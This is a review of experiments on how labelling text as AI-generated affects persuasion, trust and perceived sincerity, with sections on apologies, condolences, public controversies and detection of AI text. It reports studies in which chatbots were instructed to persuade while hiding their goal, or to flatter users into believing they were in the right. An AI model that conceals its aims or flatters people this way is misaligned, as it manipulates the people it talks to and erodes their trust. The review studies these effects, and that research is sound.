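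The two experiments also compensate for each other's weaknesses. In the chatbot study, at least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. A label can't have much effect on people who already know they are talking to an AI. Most readers in the study by Gallegos and colleagues did not know that an AI had written the text, and telling them still had no detectable effect.

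### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, moved 6.83 points less than the group that saw only the label (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26), or about half as far. The estimated movement was smaller on all 60 policy issues. People who had read the instructions argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't noticeably angrier. They also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

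Yet Costello and colleagues detected no loss when they told people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. Their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large loss, but there are also good reasons why the two disclosures might work differently.

One possible explanation is that the disclosures differed in how much they told people that they wouldn't have worked out anyway. Somebody who explains why they think the moon landings were fake and then receives a rebuttal will see from the AI's first reply that it is trying to change their mind. The campaign chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and not reveal its goal, so people may have taken it for a source of information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research on sponsored posts that fits this explanation, in which disclosure made little difference when the purpose was already obvious.

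People may also care whose purpose the AI serves. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning that ChatGPT favours the other political side cut persuasion by 28%. A milder version, without the photograph of Sam Altman, cut it by 23%. A third group read only that such models can be biased and that AI companies try to correct this. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this general caution.

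The instruction to conceal the goal may have mattered too, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the stance, the method and the instruction together, so their effects can't be separated. An experiment that disclosed the stance without any instruction to conceal it would answer this, which matters to a charity willing to state its goal openly.

### Human experts, students and influencers

A message labelled as AI-generated may be as persuasive as an unlabelled one but less persuasive than the same message under a human name. The evidence on this is mixed. Boissin and colleagues found that their chatbot changed beliefs equally well whether it was presented as an "AI" or an "expert". They also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. This one is weaker evidence about the source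 label than its size suggests, because it compares a model with neither the source nor the chatbot's tone against one that includes both and all their interactions. It is therefore evidence against six possible effects together, not against the source label alone.

Ballot and colleagues found the opposite with 554 British and American participants who were hostile to the COVID-19 vaccine. About two-thirds of them debated a pandemic conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group talked to it about their experiences with the fire department. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among debaters who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 5.88 points more among those who believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the AI label to produce the larger drop.

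The researchers supported the deception with invented backstories, typing delays and spelling mistakes, and they removed 87 people who saw through it. Those people may have been the hardest to persuade. Roughly 180 remained in the group with a supposedly human partner. If none of the 87 had changed their beliefs, including them would have reduced the advantage from nearly 6 points to under 2. That assumption is pessimistic, but it shows how much the result could depend on the excluded participants.

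The topic could also matter, as Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sources when their own health is at stake. They also suggest that attitudes to chatbots have worsened since the earlier study. No group debated the theory without being told who the partner was, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label weakened the argument or the human label strengthened it. Researchers describing their own study in Tech Policy Press found signs that a human label strengthens an argument. Beliefs changed more when people thought a human expert was correcting them, while thinking it was ChatGPT made no difference.

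In other experiments, the AI label has been an advantage. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) gave 2,116 people in four studies an argument against their own position on a divisive subject. Everyone in a study read the same words, but some believed that an AI had written them. When the subject was universal healthcare, people thought ChatGPT was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than either another participant or an expert. On the scale for persuasive intent, the expert scored 6.54 and ChatGPT 5.26.

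People were also more receptive to a vaccine argument from an AI than from a social media influencer, and more willing to share it and look for more. They felt warmer towards the other side after reading a gun control argument from an AI (40.5 on a feeling thermometer) than after reading one from an advocacy group (36.0).

These are mostly ratings and intentions, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence of actual attitude change as preliminary. The human sources were also weak comparisons, since an influencer has little expertise on vaccines and an advocacy group exists to take sides. This may explain why Lu and colleagues' participants saw the AI as the less biased source while Ballot and colleagues' participants saw it as the less neutral one. Readers probably compare the AI with the alternative they have in mind. It looks disinterested beside a gun-control lobby but may seem to have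 an agenda beside a student practising how to hold a conversation.

Ballot and colleagues attribute 3.86 of the 5.88 points to perceived neutrality. They asked about neutrality only after the debate, though, so people who had changed their minds may have rated whoever persuaded them as more neutral for that reason.

If people are open to an AI because they believe it has no agenda, a campaign can exploit that belief. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot did so until people read its instructions. Tormala gives a similar warning in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025). His team did not study whether the information was accurate, and greater openness to AI could help false claims as easily as true ones.

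### When the label lowers ratings

An AI label seems to make a news article look less accurate to the general public. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), designed to look like a BBC page. For half of the participants, it ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated the report. Unlike most studies in this area, theirs used a random sample of the population rather than volunteers from an online panel.

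The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range, and interest in the policy by 3.2% of the range. Support for basic income fell by only 0.022 points, or about 0.6%, which could easily be chance (*p* = .616).

The estimate for support is precise, since those figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.11 to +0.06 points. It is still weaker evidence than Gallegos and colleagues' result, because the researchers measured support only once and had no group that read nothing, so we can't tell whether the article persuaded anyone. Opinions on basic income are strongly partisan, and if the article changed no minds, the label had no persuasive effect to reduce.

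Half of the participants had first read a short description of generative AI and how news organisations use it. The description made the label less damaging, although Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt had expected the opposite. The label lowered accuracy ratings by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the description and 0.08 among those who had. In mid-2024 many people in Britain had barely heard of these systems, so some of the penalty may have been due to surprise. The penalty could have faded since, unless Ballot and colleagues are right that people have grown warier.

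Readers may also take a label to mean more than it does. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found that the label makes people doubt headlines even when they are true or a person wrote them, because readers assume that AI wrote the whole headline. An AI label could therefore make readers doubt Marta's letter even if the charity only used a chatbot to tidy her grammar.

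An experiment in China, also in 2024, had a stranger result. Each of 433 people read eight posts about food safety and disease written by GPT-4, four of them true and four based on rumours that scientists had debunked. Some of the posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice that the text was AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.2 points out of 5, but raised the credibility of the false ones. Judging a claim about cancer reliable comes close to believing it, so it would be wrong to treat this as only a change in ratings.

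The paper suggests that people think of machines as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts careful explanations. A simpler explanation may be that the label made people less sure of their first impressions. The study used true posts that test readers had found convincing and false posts they had found dubious, so this doubt would pull ratings of both towards the middle of the scale. The AI label on John's text messages had a similar effect, moving the ratings of his apology and his accusation towards neutral. Under either explanation, the label made false health advice slightly more credible, although it was meant to protect readers from such advice.

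### Readers who miss the label

Some labels fail because people don't notice them. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults a short text on diets, supplements or snacks, with or without a line underneath saying that ChatGPT had written it. Of the 383 people shown the line, only 41.5% said afterwards that the text had named a source, and only 135 (35%) correctly identified the source as AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition noticed the line more often.

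Inattention on this scale hides effects. If people who miss a label respond as though it weren't there, then

average effect = share who notice × effect on those who notice.

Average trust in the texts was 5.21 out of 7 with the label and 5.38 without it, a gap of 0.17 that just missed significance (*p* = .061). If the whole gap came from the 35% who knew that AI was the source, their trust must have fallen by nearly half a point (0.17 / 0.35). A direct comparison found no detectable loss of trust among them, but with so few people it could have missed a modest one. König and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations, and their interval for trust reaches 0.28, so the result is inconclusive and is not evidence that the label is harmless.

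Among readers shown an AI label, those who noticed the AI source were less willing to share the text than those who missed it (3.34 against 3.83 out of 7). Readers shown no label were in between, at 3.61. The study did not control who noticed the source, so the difference may only show that well-informed readers are choosier about what they share.

People also tend to leave out the label when they describe a text to others. König and colleagues asked everyone to draft a WhatsApp message telling a friend about the text. Of the 569 people who did, only 17 mentioned AI, although about half of the 569 had seen no label. A donor who tells her sister about the embankment will probably describe the floods without mentioning the chatbot.

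None of this explains the results of Gallegos and colleagues or Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, because nearly all of their participants noticed the label. Of those who saw it beside the chatbot, 97.8% could recall it later.

### Labels on pictures

Images are an exception to the general pattern. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Both drops exceed the 0.15 that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr treated as the smallest effect worth caring about. Willingness to share the posts fell less, by 0.15 and 0.11.

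The difference makes sense, because a photograph persuades people only if they believe it was taken at the place it shows. A picture of water up to the windows in Marta's street is evidence of a flood only if somebody took it there, and a label saying that AI made it removes that evidence. The strength of the argument that the river has flooded five times since 1990 doesn't depend on who wrote it. By the same reasoning, a label should matter for any text that persuades because of who wrote it, such as an eyewitness account. Labels do lower ratings of apologies and thank-you notes.

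### Warnings about flattery

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat them as being in the right. Earlier research had found that such sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to reconcile.

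A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate people even when they were wrong lowered users' trust in it, made it seem less objective and made them less likely to use it again. It did not detectably change whether they thought they were in the right or intended to apologise. A third banner, which added that such flattery harms relationships, was no more effective.

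Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a warning can change how people see an AI without reducing its influence. They suspect that flattery works by making people feel understood. The warnings did not weaken that feeling, and people who had read that the chatbot would take their side still felt that it cared.

The gap between perception and influence is less certain than the title implies. The third banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only the first result was significant, but the two are almost the same size. The 95% interval for the second runs from −0.20 to +0.02. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided that 0.15 was the smallest effect that would matter, so the study doesn't settle whether the banner meaningfully reduced that belief. Everybody in the study also talked to a flattering chatbot, so it can't show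 how much influence there was for a warning to remove.

### How far ratings and persuasion come apart

Comparing the two kinds of outcome helps show when they differ. Negative figures mean the disclosure made the source look worse or the message less influential.

| What people learned | Change in a rating | Change in influence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Warmth: +1.4 points out of 100* | Policy support: +0.1 points out of 100* |
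| ChatGPT wrote the article (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt) | Accuracy: −4.1% of the scale | Policy support: −0.6% of the scale* |
| The chatbot may flatter you (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Moral trust: −0.18 SD | Belief in being right: −0.08 SD* |
| ChatGPT is biased against your party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Persuasiveness: −0.31 SD | Correction of the misconception: −0.22 SD |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Warmth: −5.0 points out of 100 | Policy support: −6.8 points out of 100 |

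\* Not statistically significant.

Ratings and influence both fell when people learned that the source was working against them or had a hidden aim. They diverged slightly in the middle rows, where people learned who wrote the text or how the chatbot tends to behave, but the gap is small because ratings barely changed. No study here shows a label sharply lowering ratings of a factual argument without reducing its influence. A 4% drop in perceived accuracy is probably too small to affect anyone's politics much, however closely ratings and influence are linked.

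Ratings are still a poor guide to persuasion. No experiment that measured people's own views found a penalty close to the 15 points in the guesses about Robert and his stomach drug. Part of the reason may be that people think about the source when they are asked about it, but return to the argument when they are asked about student-athletes' pay.

These experiments mostly tested arguments from evidence. Gallegos et al. and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr both used AI-generated arguments of this kind, on policies where people were open to persuasion. Gallegos et al. expect labels to reduce persuasion more if AI starts to write appeals that are more personal and imitate a human voice. None of these studies measured whether people gave money. Their results suggest that a label under the charity's record of past floods would do little harm, but that one under a generated photograph would probably do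 some. They didn't test how a label would affect responses to Marta's account of the night on the roof.

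## Do apologies, sympathy and crisis statements lose the most?

Experiments on arguments labelled as AI-written can't show how people would react to an apology with the same label. Suppose a charity volunteer accidentally emails every donor a list of what all the others gave. That week, the charity has to apologise to the donors, send condolences to the family of a supporter who has died, and give the local paper a statement about the leak. A chatbot could draft all three. If people mind AI mainly when a message is supposed to express a feeling, the letter to the family is the riskiest and the press statement the safest.

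### Six kinds of writing

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, compared texts with six purposes, from thanking someone to describing an animal. Their 261 Japanese participants read a text and rated its supposed author. The researchers then told them what percentage of the text AI had "generated or edited", highlighted the corresponding sentences and asked them to rate the author again. GPT-4o had written all 18 texts, and the researchers invented the percentages, which ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The analysis covers 990 pairs of ratings, or 55 for each text.

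The author's ratings for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell further as the percentage rose. The purpose of the text also mattered, and the table compares each kind of writing with descriptive texts such as an encyclopedia entry. The researchers added up the answers to six or seven questions for each quality, so the figures here are those totals divided by the number of questions, which gives points on a seven-point scale. A negative figure means the author's rating fell further than it did for the author of a descriptive text.

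| Kind of writing | Trustworthiness | Caring | Competence | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal letters | −0.33* | −0.51* | +0.31* | −0.54* |
| Persuasion | +0.01 | −0.18 | +0.25* | +0.03 |
| Reflection on one's own life | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.13 | −0.16 |
| Exploring ideas | +0.09 | +0.27* | +0.04 | +0.20 |
| Fiction and poetry | +0.18 | +0.07 | +0.22* | −0.01 |

\* Statistically significant.

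Personal letters (a letter of thanks, an email to an old friend and a note to a friend in hospital) did worst on three of the four qualities. On competence they did better than descriptive texts: at the model's baseline, ratings fell by 0.34 points for letters and 0.64 for descriptive texts. Nakano and colleagues take this to mean that AI made the letter-writers seem more capable, but the figures show only a smaller fall in their perceived competence.

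AI authorship seems to weaken whatever a text would normally show about its author. An encyclopedia entry about an animal suggests that its author knows about the animal, and a thank-you letter suggests that its author is grateful. The participants' explanations fit this. For personal letters, 51 comments were about lost sincerity or AI being out of place, and 7 were about credibility or expertise. For descriptive texts, 11 comments were about sincerity or AI being out of place, and 39 were about credibility or expertise. Signal diagnosticity would predict much the same pattern.

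Warm letters also lose more partly because their authors probably start with higher ratings for caring. Few people think the author of an encyclopedia entry is especially caring, so that rating has little room to fall. The charity would still lose the goodwill, but the ratings alone don't show that people have a special rule against AI in letters.

The study is less informative about apologies because it included only one apology letter, which it grouped with a political speech and a comment on a news article as persuasive texts. On average, these three lost 0.18 points more on caring than descriptive texts did, a difference that was not significant. If the speech and the news comment lost only as much as descriptive texts did, the apology would have lost 0.54 points more (3 × 0.18), about as much as the personal letters. Readers of the persuasive texts also said 25 times that AI was inappropriate,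 compared with 29 times for personal letters and 4 to 11 times for each of the other kinds. One reader doubted the apology's sincerity despite being told that AI was responsible for only 10% of it.

Using less AI should help, but it may not close the trust gap between letters and other texts. The researchers found no sign that the extra loss of trust in letters depended on how much of the text AI had supposedly written. Their wording also didn't separate writing from editing, though Kirk and Givi's results suggest readers treat the two differently. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a clear penalty for messages written with AI assistance as well as for those AI wrote entirely.

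Of the participants told that a text contained no AI, 58 commented favourably on that or stood by their good opinion. Nakano and colleagues compare the effect to the premium on handmade goods. If the charity's director wrote the letter herself, the charity could tell the family so.

The method probably exaggerates these effects somewhat. Participants rated the same author twice within minutes, and after the first text they knew the study was about AI, so some may have lowered their ratings because they thought they were expected to. Learning about the AI after forming an impression is also more like discovering a deception than reading a label at the start. In addition, the letters participants read were addressed to somebody else.

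People were less keen on future contact with the author, the measure closest to behaviour, when the share of AI text was higher. But the kind of writing added so little to the prediction that the researchers dropped it from that model. They measured this with only two questions, so they could have missed a difference. Still, the evidence that letters lose the most covers people's opinions of the author, not their willingness to have further contact with him.

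### A company under fire

Companies often have to express regret after a scandal, but few readers expect the spokesperson to feel it deeply. Ayman Alhammad, Christopher Etheridge and Cameron Piercy tested how much it matters when such a statement is credited to AI. Dolan (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* that 447 journalism and communication students read about the fictional Chunky Chocolate Company, whose bars had made customers ill after an employee tampered with them. Each student then read a press release that gave information, expressed sympathy or apologised, and that was credited either to a spokesperson called Chris Smith or to an AI system. Alhammad had written all the versions himself, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content*.

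The supposed AI author scored 4.11 out of 7 for credibility, against 4.40 for Smith. The credibility of the message fell from 4.82 to 4.38 and the company's reputation from 4.84 to 4.49. Tone made no significant difference to any of these ratings, although students could tell the tones apart when asked.

It would be easy to conclude that apologies lose no more than plain information, but a finding about tone on average doesn't establish that. The relevant comparison is between two gaps, the human–AI gap for apologies and the human–AI gap for information. Each of the six versions had about 75 readers. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin on the difference between two such gaps would be

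1.96 × √(4 / 75) ≈ 0.45 points,

which is as large as the biggest penalty in the study. An apology could have lost twice as much as a factual release without the experiment detecting it.

Comparing different studies is cruder but covers a wider range of messages. The next table compares the losses from this experiment with those for John's text messages in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, the basic income article in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's study, and König and colleagues' nutrition texts. Each change is a percentage of the scale's full range.

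| Message with an AI label | What people rated | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Friend's apology | Sender's warmth | −18% |
| Friend's thanks | Sender's warmth | −14% |
| Company's crisis statement | Credibility of the message | −7% |
| Company's crisis statement | Company's reputation | −6% |
| News article | Accuracy | −4% |
| Nutrition text | Trust in the text | −3%* |
| Friend's accusation | Sender's warmth | +2%* |

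\* Not statistically significant. Most readers of the nutrition text also missed the label.

The apology and the thank-you note lose the most. The company statement's loss is closer to the news article's than to that of John's apology, even though a third of the students read a version that apologised. The studies measured different things, so the exact differences mean little. One likely reason for the smaller loss is that people know several people work on a company statement, and expect less real feeling in it. The chocolate company was also largely a victim of its own employee. Readers might care more about whether a company was sorry if it had ignored warnings, because it would have more to be sorry for.

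News generally seems to lose little. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 30 experiments, found a small negative effect on credibility and none on how people evaluated the news. Creative writing fits the pattern less well. A short story isn't an apology, but readers in the 16 experiments on AI disclosure still rated it lower. Justin Berg, one of the researchers, told Michigan Ross, his business school, that they had tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these reliably helped. Readers apparently want a human author even for some texts that aren't addressed to them and don't require their trust.

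Another explanation for the crisis results, from Piercy, is that the public can't hold a machine responsible. An apology admits fault as well as expressing regret, and usually promises that the thing won't happen again. If it does, the donors whose details leaked need somebody to complain to. This may limit the value of letting a chatbot sign for itself, which made readers less disgusted in Kirk and Givi's marketing experiment. "The Summit Apparel AI Chatbot" can thank a customer without causing harm, but it can't take responsibility for a leak by resigning. If donors want accountability, a director who signs a chatbot's draft still provides it, even if they doubt that she feels the regret it expresses.

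### Replies to people in distress

AI-written sympathy works well when people don't know it came from AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak reported in 2024 that AI-written replies could make people feel heard, but that labeling them as AI reduced the benefit. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of research in this area, reports that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human writing, but rate a text as less empathic when they think it came from AI. So the bereaved family might prefer the director's draft even if the chatbot's is better.

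*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) examined the second effect in nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote the replies, and the researchers varied whether participants believed they came from a human or an AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had sent them. The difference persisted across reply lengths, reply delays and language models.

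Rubin and colleagues separate empathy into understanding someone, feeling with them and caring about them. Their results came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This makes sense if readers treat statements about their own situation differently from statements about the writer's feelings, even within one message. A widow who reads "You must be dreading the first Christmas without him" can judge whether the writer has understood her situation. "My heart aches for you" is a claim about the writer, which she can't check and which is untrue if a chatbot supplied it.

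People also felt less supported by a reply presented as human if they suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped with it. The researchers didn't assign these suspicions at random, so some people may have found the reply hollow first and then suspected AI.

Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants were willing to wait days or even weeks for a human response when they could have had one from a chatbot immediately. This suggests that the preference for human sympathy affects people's choices as well as their ratings, at least when they know whether a human or a chatbot is responding and a human is eventually available.

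### Why people might believe hostility

Dunn (2026), in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*, reports on a University of Michigan study in which people doubted the authenticity of AI-written messages more readily when the messages were positive than when they were negative. If AI use weakens the evidence in a message, it should make both kind and cruel words less convincing, but the study suggests that it does not affect them equally.

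The Michigan finding counts against the claim that AI weakens warm and cold signals equally, and makes it seem more likely that AI weakens warm signals more. This is consistent with the data behind the claim, in which an AI label barely changed how people judged John's bragging and blaming.

The theory needs only a small correction, which is to account for why someone would *not* send a message. Suppose 80% of grateful directors and 20% of indifferent ones would write a donor a warm note by hand. The note's score as a sign of gratitude is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8. An indifferent director who wants the donor's goodwill but won't make the effort to write may send a note if a chatbot writes it. If the share of indifferent directors who send one rises to 60%, the score falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.57.

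Now suppose 40% of cold people and 10% of warm people would send an insulting letter. The letter also scores 0.8 as a sign of coldness. Most warm people don't send one because they don't want to insult anyone, not because it takes effort, so a chatbot that writes insults in ten seconds gives them no reason to start. Both percentages and the score therefore stay about the same. This gives people good reason to doubt an AI-written compliment more than an AI-written insult, because far more people gain from faking the compliment.

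The numbers are invented. People can also believe that hostility is authentic without holding the sender fully responsible for it. Earlier work by Hohenstein and Jung, cited in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, found that people blamed a sender less for a conversation that went badly if they knew AI had helped with the messages. Hohenstein and Jung called the AI a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A volunteer who receives a nasty AI-written email from the director might believe that the director meant it and still blame the software for the worst sentence.

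An experiment could separate these judgements by showing people a vicious message, with or without an AI label, and asking whether the sender meant it, how cold he is and how much he is to blame. Until someone does this, the charity would be unwise to expect people to blame a chatbot for the charity's rudeness.

### Sincerity and forgiveness

An apology that seems insincere can still lead to forgiveness. A donor whose details leaked may think the charity's letter is boilerplate but forgive the charity because the mistake was small. Or she may find the letter entirely sincere and still refuse to forgive, because her ex-husband now knows how much money she has. *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) was early to treat perceived authenticity and willingness to forgive as separate outcomes, which it examined in three scenario studies of a conflict between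 colleagues.

Nakano and colleagues studied a multilingual setting, where someone apologising in a foreign language may use AI because they want to get the apology right. In that case, using AI is partly a sign of effort. The researchers suggest that explaining this reason could make readers more sympathetic, but they didn't test it. They also found that people who knew more about AI tended to penalise its use less, so a colleague who uses the same tools may be more receptive to an AI-assisted apology than one who doesn't.

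Research on apologies still consists mostly of sincerity ratings. For example, Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, describes an October 2026 study in which signs of AI use made both apologies and thank-you letters seem less sincere. When participants say whether they would forgive someone in a scenario, they are only predicting their reaction, because nobody in these studies had really been wronged or had to decide whether to keep working with the person responsible.

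### Three public cases

Real controversies have higher stakes than experiments but are less controlled. In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, the equity office of Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about looking after one another. The office credited ChatGPT in a line at the bottom. Students were furious. An associate dean apologised and called using ChatGPT poor judgment, and two deans stepped back from their duties at the office while the college investigated.

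The office had been open about using AI, and that didn't help. But the email was also generic, and it referred to "shootings" in Michigan when there had been one. An equally bad email written by a human might have caused less trouble, or perhaps nearly as much. The case harmed the office's reputation and people's jobs, which sincerity scales don't measure. But only failures become news, so if another university used a chatbot to write a decent condolence email that month and nobody noticed, it is missing from the evidence.

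In Google's advertisement "Dear Sydney", shown during the 2024 Paris Olympics, a father asks the company's chatbot Gemini to help his young daughter write to her hero, the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Critics asked why anyone would want a child's fan letter written by a machine, and Google stopped showing the advertisement during the Games. Many of the critics would have valued a clumsy letter more because the girl had struggled to write it.

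Google said the advertisement had tested well before it aired. Perhaps most viewers liked it and a vocal minority didn't, or perhaps people warmed to the father and daughter until somebody pointed out that they were delegating the letter. Either way, the favourable test did not predict the public reaction. The critics were also judging the idea of delegating such a letter, and McLaughlin-Levrone might have reacted more kindly to receiving one.

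The third case, by contrast, drew a favorable response. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage incident in Arizona in 2021. At Horcasitas's sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey addressed the court. The likeness introduced itself as an AI recreation, told Horcasitas that in another life the two might have been friends, and spoke of forgiveness. The judge, Todd Lang, said that he loved it and that the forgiveness felt genuine.

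Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script for the video, so AI did not decide what it would say. Her husband and a friend helped produce it. Wales had known her brother all his life, and she had to work out what he would have wanted to say. Vanderbilt's office and the father in the advertisement had handed that part of the work to AI. The simplest version of the view that emotional messages need a human author leaves out her role. It implies that the video should have been grotesque, because a dead man can't forgive anyone and the face and voice were synthetic.

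The message Wales wrote also went against her own feelings, because she was not ready to forgive Horcasitas and wanted him to receive the maximum sentence. A message she had invented to suit herself would hardly have been forgiving, so her words were better evidence of Pelkey's character than an angry speech would have been. Lang had also heard other people describe Pelkey, and he connected the forgiveness with what they had told him. A stranger who saw only the video would have had much less reason to believe it.

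The video clearly moved the judge, but its effect on his decision is harder to see. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecutors had asked for. Wales herself had wanted that sentence, but it wasn't an obvious response to her brother's forgiveness. Lang might have given the same sentence without the video, and there was no second hearing without it to compare.

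## What audiences suspect when nothing is disclosed

Christopher Pelkey's family made sure the court knew it was watching an AI recreation, but many people who send a chatbot's words under their own name don't disclose it. Doubts about authenticity can weaken an undisclosed message only if the reader suspects that a machine wrote it. Readers who never suspect this won't discount the message for that reason, however much they would mind if they knew.

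### How well people can tell

Most people do badly when researchers ask them to guess whether AI wrote a text. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman tested readers on dating, home-rental and freelancer profiles, where self-presentation matters a great deal according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, reports that the 4,600 participants across the six experiments were right 50% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

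The readers in 2023 used rules to spot machine writing, but the rules misled them. For example, they took first-person writing and talk of family as signs of a human author, and Marta's letter has both. The rule has some basis, since the students in Appel and colleagues' experiment wrote "I" and "my" far more often than ChatGPT did. But a chatbot told to write as a flood survivor will say "I" and may well describe a father on the roof. A reader who relies on this rule will trust the machine-written letters most heavily designed to move her, and may doubt a dry but honest report by the charity's accountant.

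Teaching people to spot AI-generated text helps little. Dibia cites research in which training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, an early model, to only about 55%. With poetry, readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and rated the AI-generated poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Mitrevska and colleagues describe a study of AI-generated faces in which the people who made the most mistakes were also the most confident.

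At this level of accuracy, a reader's hunch is almost worthless. Suppose 20% of the letters she receives come from a chatbot, and she judges human and machine letters correctly 52% of the time. When she decides that a letter is AI-written, the probability that she is right is

0.2 × 0.52 / (0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.48) = 0.21.

Her hunch has raised the probability that a letter is AI-generated from 20% to 21%. If she were right 90% of the time, the probability would be 69%, so about three in ten of the letters she rejected would still have a human author.

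Some people are much better than others at detecting AI-generated text. Dibia cites work by Russell and colleagues in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the phrases that gave it away. In WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, the researcher Dugan says the experts seem to be frequent users with a lot of practice at detection. His colleague Callison-Burch adds that other people learn some telltale signs and only think they are good at it.

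Experts and amateurs disagree about the signs of AI writing. The frequent AI users in Russell and colleagues' study treated flawless grammar as a sign, while some of the Amazon reviewers Dibia studied treated bad grammar as one. Both could be right about different texts, because older and cheaper models write less well.

Evidence on newer models is thin. In the most recent test, *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 800 Americans two adverts for an invented phone, one made by people and the other with text from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama 4 and an AI-generated picture. When asked which advert was AI-generated, 58.4% chose correctly. Accuracy ranged from 75.5% for an advert that stressed the phone's popularity to 31.0% for one that warned of limited stock. The study used only one pair of adverts for each of four persuasion techniques, so these figures reflect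 the particular adverts more than people's general ability to recognise AI content. The pictures may also have helped participants identify the AI advert, a clue that readers of a letter wouldn't have.

Readers can't rely on software to identify AI-written text. Dibia cites tests on literary prose in which leading detectors caught 97% of what a model wrote from a direct request, but only 3% of what it wrote after extra training on a particular author's work.

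### Whether it occurs to anyone to ask

Participants in all of these tests were told that some of the text might be AI-generated. A letter from a charity or a friend comes with no such hint. To reproduce this ordinary situation, Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 American adults to imagine an email from somebody called Alex, who was thanking a close friend, applying for a job as a nanny or a data analyst, or commenting on a colleague's marketing project. ChatGPT had written every email, but participants didn't know that the study was about AI.

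One group received no information about how Alex had written the email. The other groups read a short description of chatbots. Some of them then learned that Alex had written every word himself, some that a chatbot had generated the whole text, and some that it could be either. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and thoughtfulness. Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a score with an average of zero.

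| What readers knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it himself | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Disclosure did great damage (*d* = 1.69), but readers who knew nothing rated Alex as highly as those who knew he had written the email. Zhu and Molnar turn such scores into an estimate of suspicion. If a reader thinks there is a probability *p* that a chatbot wrote the email, her impression should lie that far along the line between the "human" score and the "chatbot" score, so

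*p* = (her score − human score) / (chatbot score − human score).

For readers who knew it could be either, this gives (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39), or about 19%. The figure was lowest for the data analyst's cover letter, at 14%, although applicants have an obvious reason to get help with one.

For readers with no information, the formula gives a suspicion slightly below zero. At the limit of the 95% confidence interval, their score would be 0.08 below the human score, and even that would imply a suspicion of only 0.08 / 1.33, or 6%.

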